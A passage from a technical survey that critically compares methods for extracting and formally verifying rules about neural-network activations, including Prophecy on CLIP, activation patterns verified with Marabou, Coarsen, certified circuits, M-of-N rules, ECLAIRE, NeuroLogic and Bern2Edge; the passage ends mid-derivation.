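Gopinath and colleagues also applied Prophecy to the image-caption model CLIP, to learn rules that predict whether CLIP is right or wrong about an image. They used CLIP to tell cars from trucks, and it was right for 98.12% of 5,173 images. They took all 97 images that CLIP got wrong and 400 that it got right, and recorded 263,168 activations for each image from one middle layer.

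The paper's precision and recall figures imply that CLIP classified 100 of the test images correctly and the other 49 incorrectly. These counts give a simple baseline, which is the precision of a rule that applies to every test image.

| Consequent | Support | Training precision | Test precision | Test recall | Baseline precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP is right | 277 | 100% | 66.99% | 69.00% | 67.1% |
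| CLIP is wrong | 21 | 100% | 36.36% | 8.16% | 32.9% |

The rule for correct answers does no better than assuming that CLIP is always right. The rule for mistakes does slightly better than its baseline, but it applied to only 11 test images and was right about four of them. The test results do not support the potential that Gopinath and colleagues see in these rules.

The training precision was misleading because there were only 348 training images, about one for every 750 activations. With that many activations to choose from, a tree can easily find thresholds that separate the training images by chance.

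In another experiment, the rules also had to distinguish cars from trucks. The rule for correctly classified cars had a test precision of 59.09%, and the one for correctly classified trucks 58.70%. Each of these groups makes up about a third of the test images, so both rules were more precise than picking images at random. But CLIP classified about 70% of the cars and 64% of the trucks in the test set correctly, so a rule that recognised all cars or all trucks would have been more precise still.

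Gopinath and colleagues report no proof for any of the CLIP rules. A solver could at most prove that certain activations always lead to the answer "car" or "truck". As with the digits, it could not check whether that answer is correct.

### Uses that need no proof

Some applications, such as run-time monitoring, which warns users when a network's answer may be wrong, only need rules that are usually right. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) used Prophecy to learn separate rules for correct and incorrect answers at several layers. For each new input, each of these layers votes "correct" or "incorrect" and the majority decides, with a tie counting as "uncertain". A wrong majority vote causes a false alarm or a missed error but does not contradict any guarantee.

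Pinconschi and colleagues compared this monitor with two others on networks for image and tabular data. DeepInfer, which derives conditions on the inputs from the network's weights, generally gave the best results, although they had to modify it to handle images. Prophecy was the only one of the three that worked on both kinds of data without changes. The 2025 version follows the decision tree directly instead of searching a list of rules, which reduced the time per check by about 70% on average.

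Rules can also reduce computation. If the activations in an early layer match a rule for some class, the program can return that class and skip the remaining layers. Gopinath and colleagues tried this in 2019 on an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, using rules with a precision of at least 98% on a separate set of images. Running the network took 22% less time, and accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%. With rules proved for all inputs, the shortcut could never change a prediction, but they tested the rules on data instead because proving them would have taken a lot of computation.

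## Activation patterns that certify a class, and the smallest ones that do

Prophecy can learn many rules for each class, usually from the neurons of a single layer. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) instead build one rule per class from neurons in all hidden layers. The "if" part of the rule is an activation pattern, which requires some neurons to be on and others to be off and leaves the rest free. Once a verifier has proved that the network assigns the class to every input that fits the pattern, anyone can certify a new prediction by running the network once and checking that its on/off states match the pattern.

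Geng and colleagues wanted proofs that apply to images outside the training data, which most verification tasks don't provide because they cover only small boxes around single images. In the 2021 verification competition, the largest change allowed to any MNIST pixel was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel, so boxes of this size around the training images contain no test images. Making the boxes much larger doesn't help, because they soon include altered images that the network misclassifies.

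### Building a pattern by counting

To build the pattern for a class, Geng and colleagues run the network on all training images of that class and count how often each neuron is on. The pattern requires a neuron to be on if it is on for at least a chosen fraction δ of the images, and off if it is on for at most 1 − δ of them. Any other neuron can be on or off.

The small network with neurons A, B, C and D predicts class 1 for three of the five inputs in the earlier table. For all three, A and C are on and D is off, while B is on for only one. With δ = 1.00, the pattern is "A on, C on, D off". With δ = 0.6, the pattern also includes "B off", because B is off for two of the three inputs. Lowering δ therefore makes the pattern longer and harder for an input to match, although Geng and colleagues call this "relaxing" it.

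Because δ applies to each neuron separately, the share of images that fit the whole pattern can be far below δ. One of their patterns for δ = 0.99 has 751 conditions. An image must meet all of them to fit the pattern, and each condition may exclude a different 1% of the images.

The table shows how δ affects the pattern for the digit 0, using the 980 zeros in the MNIST test set.

| δ | Zeros that fit | Share of all zeros | Other digits that fit |
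|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 98.7% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 79.1% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 38.4% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 11.3% | 0 |

Lowering δ from 1.00 to 0.99 removes 19 of the 20 intruders but also loses 192 zeros. Lowering it to 0.95 removes the last intruder but loses another 399 zeros, and lowering it to 0.90 only loses more zeros.

An intruder does not necessarily make the rule false, because the counts use the true labels instead of the network's predictions. Geng and colleagues show several intruders that the network misclassifies and argue that a person would also question the labels of these intruders.

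### What the verifier proves about a pattern

Geng and colleagues use Marabou to check three properties:

- **No overlap:** no input fits the patterns of two different classes.
- **Certain alone:** the network assigns the class to every input that fits its pattern.
- **Certain within a box:** the network assigns the class to every input that fits the pattern and also lies in a box around a given image.

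Two patterns cannot overlap if one requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off. For other pairs, Marabou has to search for an input that fits both. With δ = 1.00, Geng and colleagues constructed such an input for every pair of digits. At most one of the ten patterns can therefore guarantee its class by itself, because the network cannot assign two classes to the same input. With δ = 0.99, they proved that no two patterns overlap. This doesn't show that the patterns guarantee their classes, since an input that fits only the pattern for 0 could still get a different label.

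The paper's best-known figure is that 84% of the test images of the digit 1 (959 of 1,135) fit the pattern for δ = 0.99. Marabou proved that this pattern alone guarantees the label 1 for every input that fits it, anywhere in the input space. With δ = 1.00, 1,124 of the images fit, but that pattern has counterexamples. Even within a box of 0.2 around one image, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine other digits for it.

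The abstract gives the 84% as a share of "the data on MNIST", but the digit 1 has the highest share of all ten digits. Of the 10,000 test images, 7,815 fit the pattern of their own class at δ = 0.99. Geng and colleagues report a proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1. No such proof is possible for the digit 9, because in one of their tests within a box, Marabou found an input that fits the 0.99 pattern for 9 but scores at least as high for 4 as for 9.

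The tests within a box used seven images from the competition that the network is known to misread after small changes. Adding the 0.99 patterns allowed proofs of the correct label for all seven within a box of 0.05 and for six within a box of 0.3. These proofs cover only inputs that fit the pattern, which excludes the misread versions. Those versions are still in the box, so the network is no more robust than before.

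Results were weaker for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The network has 2,568 ReLUs, and no pattern exists for δ = 1.00. Geng and colleagues tested seven images, each against only one rival class. Within a box of 0.12, they proved the label for none of the images with δ = 0.99 and for three with δ = 0.90. The other four tests at δ = 0.90 produced counterexamples, so the patterns for those four classes do not guarantee the class on their own either.

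### Removing conditions that the proof does not need

Counting selects every neuron that usually agrees, whether or not a proof depends on it. Each unnecessary condition excludes inputs for no benefit. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* presents an algorithm called Coarsen that removes such conditions:

1. Check the full pattern, and stop if the verifier cannot prove it.
2. Free one neuron and check the pattern again.
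3. If the proof succeeds, leave the neuron free. Otherwise, restore its condition.
4. Do the same for each remaining neuron in the pattern.

Gopinath and colleagues used a similar method in 2019, but it starts from a single input, whereas Coarsen starts from a pattern for a whole class.

In the small network, the pattern for δ = 0.6 is "A on, B off, C on, D off". Coarsen can free A and then B, because C is larger than D whenever C is on and D is off. It cannot free C, because the input (−1, −1) turns both C and D off, and the network does not predict class 1 there. It can free D, because C and D are never on together, and this leaves the pattern "C on".

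If Coarsen tries C and D first, it can free both, leaving "A on, B off". Both this pattern and "C on" are prime implicants, because neither would still certify the class if any of its conditions were removed. But "C on" covers more inputs, since every input that turns A on and B off also turns C on, while (1, 0) turns on both B and C. A minimal pattern is therefore not always the shortest or the one that covers the most inputs.

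Coarsen needs to try each neuron only once because certainty is monotonic, meaning that adding a condition to a rule that is certain can never create an exception. Suppose Coarsen restores the condition on C because some input would break the rule without it. Later steps only remove conditions, so the same input would still break the rule if C were freed at the end. Coarsen therefore makes at most about one verifier call per neuron. Trying all patterns in order of size, smallest first, would find the shortest one, but could take 2ⁿ − 1 calls for n neurons.

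In the experiments, each verifier call had a five-minute limit, and a neuron kept its condition if time ran out. The final pattern still certifies the class, but with more time the verifier might have freed more neurons.

### Fewer calls to the verifier

The paper also presents two faster methods. One of them, StochCoarsen, drops the conditions on a random group of neurons at once. If the proof still succeeds, it continues from the shorter pattern; otherwise, it draws another group. If s of the conditions are enough for a proof and each condition is kept with probability θ, a draw keeps all s with probability θˢ. Setting θ to e^(−1/s) makes this about 37%, which balances the number of conditions dropped in each step against the chance that the proof succeeds.

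OptAdvPrune starts with adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the network misclassifies. A pattern that certifies a class must exclude all of them, so each example must violate at least one of its conditions. OptAdvPrune keeps every condition that at least one example violates, drops the rest and calls the verifier only at the end. The proof can fail if the attacks used to find the examples missed some misclassified inputs. In that case, the pattern can serve as a starting point for the other methods.

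The table compares the methods on the digit 0 for an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons.

| Method | Conditions | Verifier calls | Test zeros covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.51% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.78% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.01% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.32% |

Coarsen removed 271 conditions and gained 27 percentage points of coverage. Its pattern covers about as many zeros as the one for δ = 1.00 in the 2022 paper, so a proof does not require most of the coverage loss seen at δ = 0.99. StochCoarsen needed less than 5% as many calls as Coarsen but kept 52 more conditions. Its speed was observed in experiments and is not guaranteed by theory, because the theoretical upper limit for a case like this is more than 8,000 calls, far more than Coarsen needs.

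The paper also estimates that Coarsen's pattern for 0 covers a region about 10⁸ times larger than the original one. Because an MNIST image has 784 pixels, widening the range of every pixel by only 2.4% would increase the volume by the same factor. The estimate comes from a box that extends from one training image along each pixel separately, so the box may include points that don't fit the pattern.

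A smaller network for diagnosing breast cancer, with four layers of 32 neurons, gave similar results. Coarsen shortened the patterns for the two classes from 102 and 93 conditions to 31 and 32. Coverage of the test data rose from 81.40% to 95.35% for one class and from 80.28% to 94.37% for the other. The paper describes the neurons OptAdvPrune selects as an upper bound on the neurons that matter, but they did not include six of the 31 neurons in one of Coarsen's patterns.

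Some of the MNIST figures may be unreliable. The original pattern's coverage is 71.51% for 0 and 70.11% for 1, but the 2022 paper reports 79% and 84% for the same δ. The reason for the difference is unclear. The appendix also lists identical Coarsen results within each of three groups of digits (0, 2 and 7; 1, 3 and 8; 4, 5 and 9), probably because of a copying error. If the 2022 counterexample is correct and the network is the same, Coarsen should have stopped at its first check for 9.

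### How much of a class one pattern can cover

For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, coverage can be measured by area instead of by test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* examines the region where the network advises a weak left turn in head-on encounters in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict".

| What the proof covers | Share of the "weak left" region |
|---|---|
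| Boxes around three reference points | 4.23% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three points | 7.64% |
| One pattern that the three points share | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after coarsening | 32.43% |

Patterns cover more than boxes do because their regions can be slanted and irregular. But even the best pattern leaves two thirds of the region without a guarantee. A single pattern requires all its conditions to hold, while different parts of a class may depend on different neurons. Prophecy's trees avoid this restriction by allowing several rules per class, though each needs its own proof.

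Another limitation is that "on" includes every activation above zero, so a pattern cannot distinguish a weak activation from a strong one. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) builds on activation patterns but learns a threshold for each neuron, chosen to separate one class from the others.

No verifier could handle VGG-19, a photograph classifier and the largest network in the paper, but OptAdvPrune could still be used because it can select neurons without one. The experiment was limited to five classes and the fully connected layers, which have 8,192 neurons. The patterns covered 23% to 41% of the test images of their class. For two classes, they covered fewer images than the longer patterns they came from. Dropping conditions cannot reduce the number of images a pattern covers, so the shorter patterns must differ in some other way or the figures contain an error.

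Instead of proving that the patterns guarantee a class, the researchers created 100 adversarial examples for each selected image, and none fit the pattern of the original class. This is encouraging for using the patterns as a warning system, but it is weak evidence for a guarantee, because the attacks were designed only to change the network's answer. An attack also designed to stay within the pattern would be a harder test.

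### Proving that the other neurons do not matter

An activation pattern specifies which neurons must be on or off. Researchers who study circuits try to find which neurons a network needs to produce a certain output. A circuit is a part of a network that they believe is responsible for some behaviour. They usually test it by patching, which means replacing the activations of all other neurons, for example with zeros or averages, and checking whether the output stays about the same. But a circuit can pass with those replacement values and fail with others.

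Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace this test with a proof. They call a circuit patching-robust if its output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full network's output for every combination of activations that the neurons outside the circuit can reach on a given set of inputs. The set of inputs is a small box around an image.

To check this, they join two copies of the network into one larger network:

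1. The first copy is the full network. Its input can be any image in the box.
2. The second copy receives the original image. Neurons in the circuit calculate their activations as usual, and all other neurons take theirs from the first copy.
3. The verifier checks whether any input to the first copy can push the second copy's output outside the tolerance.

The first copy computes all the replacement activations from a single image, so they can always occur together. This avoids the false alarms that separate intervals for each neuron could cause.

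Hadad and colleagues also prove a property called input robustness. For this proof, both copies receive the same input, but the second copy has all neurons outside the circuit fixed at constants such as zero. The verifier checks that the two outputs never differ by more than the tolerance for any image in the box, which shows that the circuit can imitate the full network there.

### Why minimal circuits are harder to find

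A circuit can be shortened in the same way as a pattern, by removing one neuron at a time and keeping each change that the verifier can prove. However, the result may not be minimal. Hadad and colleagues give an example with one input x between 0 and 1 and three hidden neurons:

- v₁ = max(0, x)
- v₂ = max(0, x)
- v₃ = x

The output is v₁ − v₂ + v₃, which always equals x. Setting v₁ or v₃ to zero gives 0 instead of x, and setting v₂ to zero gives 2x. No neuron can be removed on its own, so the search keeps all three. But v₁ and v₂ cancel each other out, so v₃ alone is enough.

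The search fails because monotonicity does not hold. The circuit with only v₃ is correct, but adding v₁ makes it wrong. Adding a neuron changes the circuit's calculation, unlike adding a condition to a pattern, which can only exclude inputs.

Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity returns if the circuit is both input-robust and patching-robust, the box that supplies the replacement activations contains the box of inputs, and any reachable activations of one group of neurons can occur together with any reachable activations of another. Adding a neuron to the circuit then replaces an arbitrary reachable value with the neuron's true value, a case the proof already covered.

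The last condition is very hard to meet. The small network violates it because C and D can each be on, but never at the same time. Any network violates it when one neuron's activation limits another's, which is common in trained networks. The experiments use boxes of suitable sizes, but Hadad and colleagues report no test of this condition, so their circuits may not be minimal. The proofs that the circuits are robust do not depend on this condition.

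Even with monotonicity, removing neurons one at a time may miss the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues also look for blocking sets, which are groups of neurons from which every valid circuit must include at least one. The smallest selection that includes a neuron from each blocking set gives a lower limit on the size of any valid circuit, and if that selection is a valid circuit, no smaller one exists. For an MNIST network, they checked all groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of verifier calls per image. Some circuits from the simpler search matched the lower limit.

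### What the proofs cost and what they cover

The table compares circuits found with zero patching to circuits found by proving patching robustness with the verifier α,β-CROWN. The components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other networks. The "Robust" column gives the share of the zero-patching circuits that are patching-robust.

| Dataset | Components | Kept with zero patching | Robust | Kept with proof | Time with proof |
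|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 20.0 | 58.0% | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 32.6 | 38.0% | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

Zero patching and patching with averages both took less than a second per circuit. With averages, between 33% and 63% of the circuits were robust. These shares exclude circuits for which the verifier timed out, as it did in 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases. All circuits found with proofs are robust by design, because the search accepts only removals it can prove. More usefully, the proofs required hardly any additional components. On CIFAR-10, however, the proved circuits contain 91% of the filters, so they are little help in identifying which filters matter.

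The gap was larger for input robustness. Circuits found by testing sample images were robust in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. On MNIST, these circuits averaged 12.6 neurons and 19.2% were robust, while the proved circuits averaged 15.8 neurons.

The size of a proved circuit depends heavily on the size of the box. For patching robustness on MNIST, the average circuit grows from 11.3 neurons when pixels can change by up to 0.005 to 23.2 neurons when they can change by up to 0.05. If the box contained only the original image, the replacement activations would equal the true ones, and a circuit with no neurons would pass. A small circuit may therefore mean that few neurons matter, or that the other neurons could vary only slightly within the box.

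Each circuit applies only to boxes around three images, whereas the certified pattern for the digit 1 applies to the whole input space. The guarantees also differ, because in the main experiments with classifiers, Hadad and colleagues limit only the change in the correct class's score, to 0.5 for patching robustness on MNIST. Other classes' scores can change by more, so the proof does not guarantee that the circuit predicts the same class as the network. In another MNIST experiment, they required the winning class to stay ahead of the runner-up throughout the box. The proved circuits then had 12.0 neurons on average. Circuits tested on samples had 5.2 on average, and 73% of them were robust.

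### Circuits that do not depend on a few examples

The name "certified circuits" also refers to a different kind of guarantee. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the problem that swapping a few example images can change which neurons a search selects. They run the same search on many random subsets of the examples and count how often it selects each neuron. A neuron belongs to the circuit if the search selects it in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and it stays out if the search omits it in more than a fraction τ. Otherwise, the method makes no decision, and the neuron is also left out of the final circuit.

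With a chosen level of statistical confidence, a decision about a neuron stays the same when up to r examples are added, deleted or replaced. The value of r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down, where p is the probability of deleting each example from a subset. For instance, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9 give r = 5.

This guarantee covers how the search responds to its data, so it does not limit how far the circuit's output can be from the network's. But it needs no verifier and works with any search method. Anani and colleagues applied it to image classifiers and to the language model GPT-2. On images that differed from the examples in style or quality, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 41% fewer neurons.

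## Rules for deep hidden layers judged by fidelity and size

Proofs about deep networks often take too long or cover only small regions, so many researchers skip them. They instead measure how often the extracted rules agree with the network on test inputs and how long the rules are.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, used these two measurements to test whether hidden neurons in deep networks have short, accurate descriptions. They chose M-of-N rules, the format Towell and Shavlik had used in 1993.

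### Turning activations into yes-or-no conditions

Before searching for rules, the method gives every neuron a threshold and counts the neuron as "on" when its activation is at or above that value. For the neuron to be explained, it picks the threshold that removes the most uncertainty about the network's predicted label (the highest information gain). In an example from *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019), a neuron has activations of 0.5, 0 and −1.5 for three inputs, which the network labels 1, 1 and 0, so a threshold of 0 separates the two labels perfectly.

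Each neuron that feeds into this target gets its threshold in the same way, except that the threshold is chosen to be as informative as possible about whether the target is on. An input neuron can therefore have a different threshold for each target.

The search then ranks the inputs by the size of their weights. Inputs with positive weights contribute the condition "on", and those with negative weights contribute "off". The search considers only M-of-N rules that use the first N conditions in this ranking, for every N and every M. For a neuron with 128 inputs, that leaves 8,256 rules, plus the two trivial rules "always on" and "never on". A computer can test them all in parallel.

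Odense proves that this shortlist contains the most accurate M-of-N rule if all inputs are binary and every combination is equally likely. In a trained network, inputs are usually correlated. Two inputs with large weights may then carry nearly the same information, and replacing one of them with a lower-ranked input could give a better rule.

### One score for error and complexity

The error E(R) of a rule R is the share of test inputs for which the rule and the neuron disagree. It counts both predicting "on" when the neuron is off and predicting "off" when it is on. These rules are therefore meant to describe the neuron completely, whereas a rule that is certain makes no prediction when its antecedent fails.

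To measure complexity, Odense and d'Avila Garcez write the M-of-N rule as a list of ordinary "and" rules and count the conditions. "At least 2 of 3" becomes three rules with two conditions each, so the count is 6. In general it is M × (N choose M), where "N choose M" is the number of ways to pick M items from N. They take the logarithm and divide it by the highest value possible for a neuron with n inputs:

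C(R) = log(M × (N choose M)) / log(k × (n choose k)), where k is (n + 1)/2, rounded up

The search returns the rule with the lowest total score

L(R) = E(R) + β × C(R)

The number β sets how much accuracy the user will give up for a shorter rule. With β = 0, only the error counts.

Odense demonstrates the trade-off on a neuron in the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The neuron takes a patch of 25 pixels as input, and the search found four different rules as β increased. The last four columns show the formula applied to the rules' errors and complexities.

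| Rule | Error | Complexity | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 6.1% | 0.227 | 0.084 | 0.106 | 0.288 | 0.742 |
| 2 of 4 | 7.7% | 0.138 | 0.091 | 0.105 | 0.215 | 0.491 |
| 2 of 3 | 10.0% | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.199 | 0.397 |
| 1 of 1 | 33.0% | 0 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.330 |

The best rule is "3 of 6" for β = 0.1, "2 of 4" for 0.2, "2 of 3" for 1 and "1 of 1" for 3. Reducing the rule from six conditions to three lowers accuracy by about four percentage points, but reducing it to one lowers accuracy by another 23.

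Some of the error could come from allowing only M-of-N rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez checked this on small networks by using CORELS, a slower program that finds the best possible list of rules for a given length penalty. At similar complexity, the M-of-N rules were at most about three percentage points less accurate than the CORELS rules. CORELS ran out of memory on a network with a single layer of 25 hidden neurons, so this comparison is weak evidence about large networks.

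### Which layers have short and accurate rules

The main experiment uses three networks that classify MNIST digits. Each has two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 neurons and a softmax layer, which turns the final scores into one probability per digit. The first network uses ReLUs in its convolutional layers, and the second uses tanh, a smooth curve between −1 and 1. The third is an autoencoder whose first three layers were trained without labels before the softmax layer was added. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested the rules on 5,000 images. They gave each layer's rules the network's true activations from the previous layer, so each layer's result reflects only its own rules.

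- **Convolutional layers:** Rules for the tanh network can be much shorter than those for the ReLU network at the same error, but errors remain at every length. In the second layer, the tanh rules have an error of 6.6% at a complexity of 0.18 and 8.4% at 0.048.
- **Layer of 128 neurons:** In the ReLU and tanh networks, this layer is much harder to describe than the first two, and no rule is both short and accurate. The autoencoder's rules are better here.
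- **Softmax layer:** In the ReLU and tanh networks, short rules are accurate. For the autoencoder, the search found no accurate rules of any length, although the paper's abstract lists autoencoders among the successes.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many inputs to the 128-neuron layer are individually too weak to be included in a rule but have a large effect together.

They repeated the softmax test on two more datasets. Accuracy in this table means agreement with the network.

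| Dataset | Inputs to the softmax layer | Accuracy, β = 0 | Complexity | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128 | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 1,024 | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |
| Olivetti (40 people's faces) | 256 | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |

According to the abstract, rules that use as few as 3 of 128 units often reach over 99%. The average MNIST rule is longer, since a complexity of 0.06 corresponds to something like "3 of 9". It is still much easier to read than a rule with a complexity of 0.7, which has roughly 10²⁷ conditions when written out. Accepting a 0.9-percentage-point drop in accuracy removes almost all of those conditions.

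The accuracies overstate how good the rules are, because each rule only decides whether one class applies. A rule that never predicts its class is right about 90% of the time with ten digits and about 97.5% with 40 faces. Errors also add up across classes. If ten rules are each wrong for 1.3% of images, up to 13% of images could have at least one wrong rule.

### What happens when rules from several layers are chained

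A complete explanation would have to link the pixels to the label, using the conclusions of one layer's rules as the conditions of the next layer's rules. Odense did not build such a chain. One obstacle is that each target neuron has its own thresholds for its inputs, so the thresholds don't match. Averaging them or choosing them from the top layer down would solve this but reduce accuracy somewhat.

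The bigger obstacle is that errors pass upwards. Take the rule "at least 3 of 5" and suppose that the rules in the layer below get each of its five conditions wrong 5% of the time, independently of each other. All five are then right in only 77% of cases. What this does to the conclusion depends on how many conditions truly hold:

- If all five hold, the conclusion is wrong only if at least three flip, which happens about 0.1% of the time.
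- If exactly three hold, the conclusion is wrong about 13% of the time.

The errors therefore grow fastest for inputs near a rule's limit, and the next layer adds its own. Correlation between the errors could reduce or increase the total. Odense concludes that a chain of rules through the layers is "bottlenecked" by its least accurate layer, and that no accurate chain exists for the networks in the experiments. This is reasonable but unproven, since the label might hardly depend on the neurons with the worst rules.

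### How ECLAIRE avoids long chains

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, present a method called ECLAIRE that needs only two learning steps, however deep the network is:

1. For each hidden layer, train a decision tree to predict the network's label from that layer's activations, and turn the tree into rules.
2. For each of these rules, mark which training inputs satisfy its antecedent. Train a second tree to predict these marks directly from the network's inputs.
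3. Keep the paths of the second tree that predict "satisfied", and give them the label of the original rule.
4. Combine the rules from all layers. For a new input, the matching rules vote, and an input that matches no rule gets a default label.

Two earlier methods, DeepRED and REM-D, work backwards one layer at a time and replace each condition in a rule separately. If a rule has three conditions and each needs ten rules to describe it, they produce 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. ECLAIRE replaces all of a rule's conditions at once, so the rule counts add instead of multiplying. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the data and the network.

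The best way to test whether the hidden layers help is to compare the extracted rules with a single decision tree trained only on the network's inputs and outputs.

| Dataset | ECLAIRE fidelity | Rules | Single tree fidelity | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 91.4% | 87 | 53.0% | 1 |
| Breast cancer subtypes (MB-ER) | 94.7% | 48 | 93.0% | 22 |
| Telescope signals (MAGIC) | 87.4% | 396 | 85.4% | 58 |
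| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 94.6% | 1,485 | 94.1% | 151 |
| 26 letters | 55.7% | 1,219 | 60.3% | 468 |

The hidden layers helped most on XOR, where the label depends on whether exactly one of two features is above one half. Neither feature predicts the label by itself, so the single tree had no useful split, but the hidden layers had already combined the two. On the medical and physics data, ECLAIRE gained at most two percentage points and needed at least twice as many rules. On the letters it did worse, and its rules gave a different answer from the network almost half the time. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think that with 26 classes, too few training inputs satisfy each intermediate rule for the second tree to learn from.

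### NeuroLogic: thresholds on the most important neurons

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, extract rules from much larger networks with a method called NeuroLogic. It starts from the activation patterns described in the previous section:

1. For each class, find the neurons in a chosen layer that are usually on for that class and not for others.
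2. In the layer before, select the neurons that contribute most to them, measured by the average of weight times activation.
3. Give each selected neuron the threshold that best separates the class, by maximising the share of the class's inputs at or above it plus the share of other inputs below it. "At or above the threshold" is now a yes-or-no condition, which they call a predicate.
4. Run the training inputs of the class and list every combination of true and false predicates that occurs. A new input fits the class if it matches any combination on the list.

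On an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, each digit has about 18 predicates but more than 1,600 combinations, even after rare ones are removed. The rule-based classifier assigns a label only if an input fits exactly one class. It labels 89.38% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.64% for the network. For ResNet50, a large photograph classifier, NeuroLogic uses only the final layer, with 15 predicates and about 236 combinations per class. The rules label 71.27% of images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the network.

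These figures measure accuracy on the true labels, so they only set limits on the fidelity. On MNIST, the rules must agree with the network on between 87.0% and 91.7% of the test images. On ResNet50, assuming both figures come from the same images, the range is 47.4% to 95.1%. The ResNet50 rules might therefore reproduce the network almost perfectly or be right about largely different images than the network is.

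Geng and colleagues also look for the meaning of each predicate by masking parts of an image until the predicate becomes false. This gives readable rules such as "if nose, ears and legs are present, the image shows an English springer", a breed of dog.

### Bern2Edge and ECLAIRE on the same data

*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) produces much shorter rule lists by changing the network first. It trains a small network, whose activation functions are adjustable polynomials, to imitate a larger one. It then cuts each activation curve at its turning points and bends, and at regular intervals. Each piece corresponds to a range of the neuron's weighted sum, so each rule condition has the form "this weighted sum of the inputs lies between these two limits". Wurm would call these oblique rules.

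The method combines such conditions and keeps a rule if the network predicts the same label for at least 85% of the training inputs that match it, so a rule can contradict the network on up to 15% of them. If several rules apply to an input, the method uses the one with the highest agreement in training. If none applies, it uses a small decision tree.

On MAGIC, a penalty for overlapping rules controls the length of the list.

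| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLAIRE | 396 | 3.82 | 84.6% | 87.4% |
| Bern2Edge, low penalty | 44 | 1.86 | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Bern2Edge, high penalty | 24 | 1.87 | 82.8% | 94.6% |

Gamal El-Din and colleagues print 89.4% as ECLAIRE's fidelity, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report 87.4% for MAGIC and 89.4% for a different dataset.

Bern2Edge reaches almost the same accuracy with clearly fewer rules. The fidelities are harder to compare because ECLAIRE's rules approximate an ordinary ReLU network, while Bern2Edge's approximate a network whose activation functions suit the extraction. An ECLAIRE condition compares one feature with one threshold, but a Bern2Edge condition can involve three features, their weights and two limits, so a Bern2Edge rule set with half as many conditions may still take more than half as long to read.

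The MAGIC comparison does not include coverage. On census data used to predict income, the rules for five networks covered 77.6% to 89.5% of test inputs with a high penalty and 89.9% to 95.8% with a low penalty. The fallback tree handled the rest.

### Where the rules and the network disagree

The advantages of these methods are mainly practical. They work on networks too large for a verifier, and a default label or fallback tree gives an answer for every input, whereas Thrun's proved rules left some inputs without one. Approximate rules can also be far shorter. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves rule sets that imitate a network's answers, and one version also selects for few conditions. On a diabetes dataset, this reduced the average rule set from 103 conditions to 6, while accuracy changed from 72.0% to 72.4%.

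The main objection is that disagreements are not spread evenly over the inputs, so a rule that agrees with the network 99% of the time may fail on exactly the cases someone wanted explained. Odense and d'Avila Garcez replaced the softmax layer of their MNIST network with its most accurate rules and tested them on 1,000 adversarial images, all of which the network had misclassified. The rules classified 376 of them correctly. That is good if the goal is a better classifier, but it means the rules contradicted the network on at least 37.6% of these images, although each rule agreed with it on 99.6% of ordinary ones.

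Unusual inputs had a similar effect in experiments by Kodavanti and colleagues, who trained a breast cancer network on the middle 80% of the data and set aside patients with extreme values. On new data from the middle, the network was always right and the rules were right 94.7% of the time, so they disagreed in 5.3% of cases. On the extreme values, the network's accuracy fell to 75.9% while the rules reached 90.9%, so they disagreed in at least 15% of cases.

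The inputs that no rule covers can also be harder for the network to classify. Gamal El-Din and colleagues found that one of their census networks was right on 71.9% of these inputs, compared with 84.4% overall.

### What a test without failures establishes

A sample without failures does put a limit on how often a rule is likely to fail. Suppose a rule fails for a share p of the inputs that satisfy its antecedent. The probability that n randomly drawn inputs of this kind contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so large that this probability is below 5%, a test without failures is good evidence against it. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

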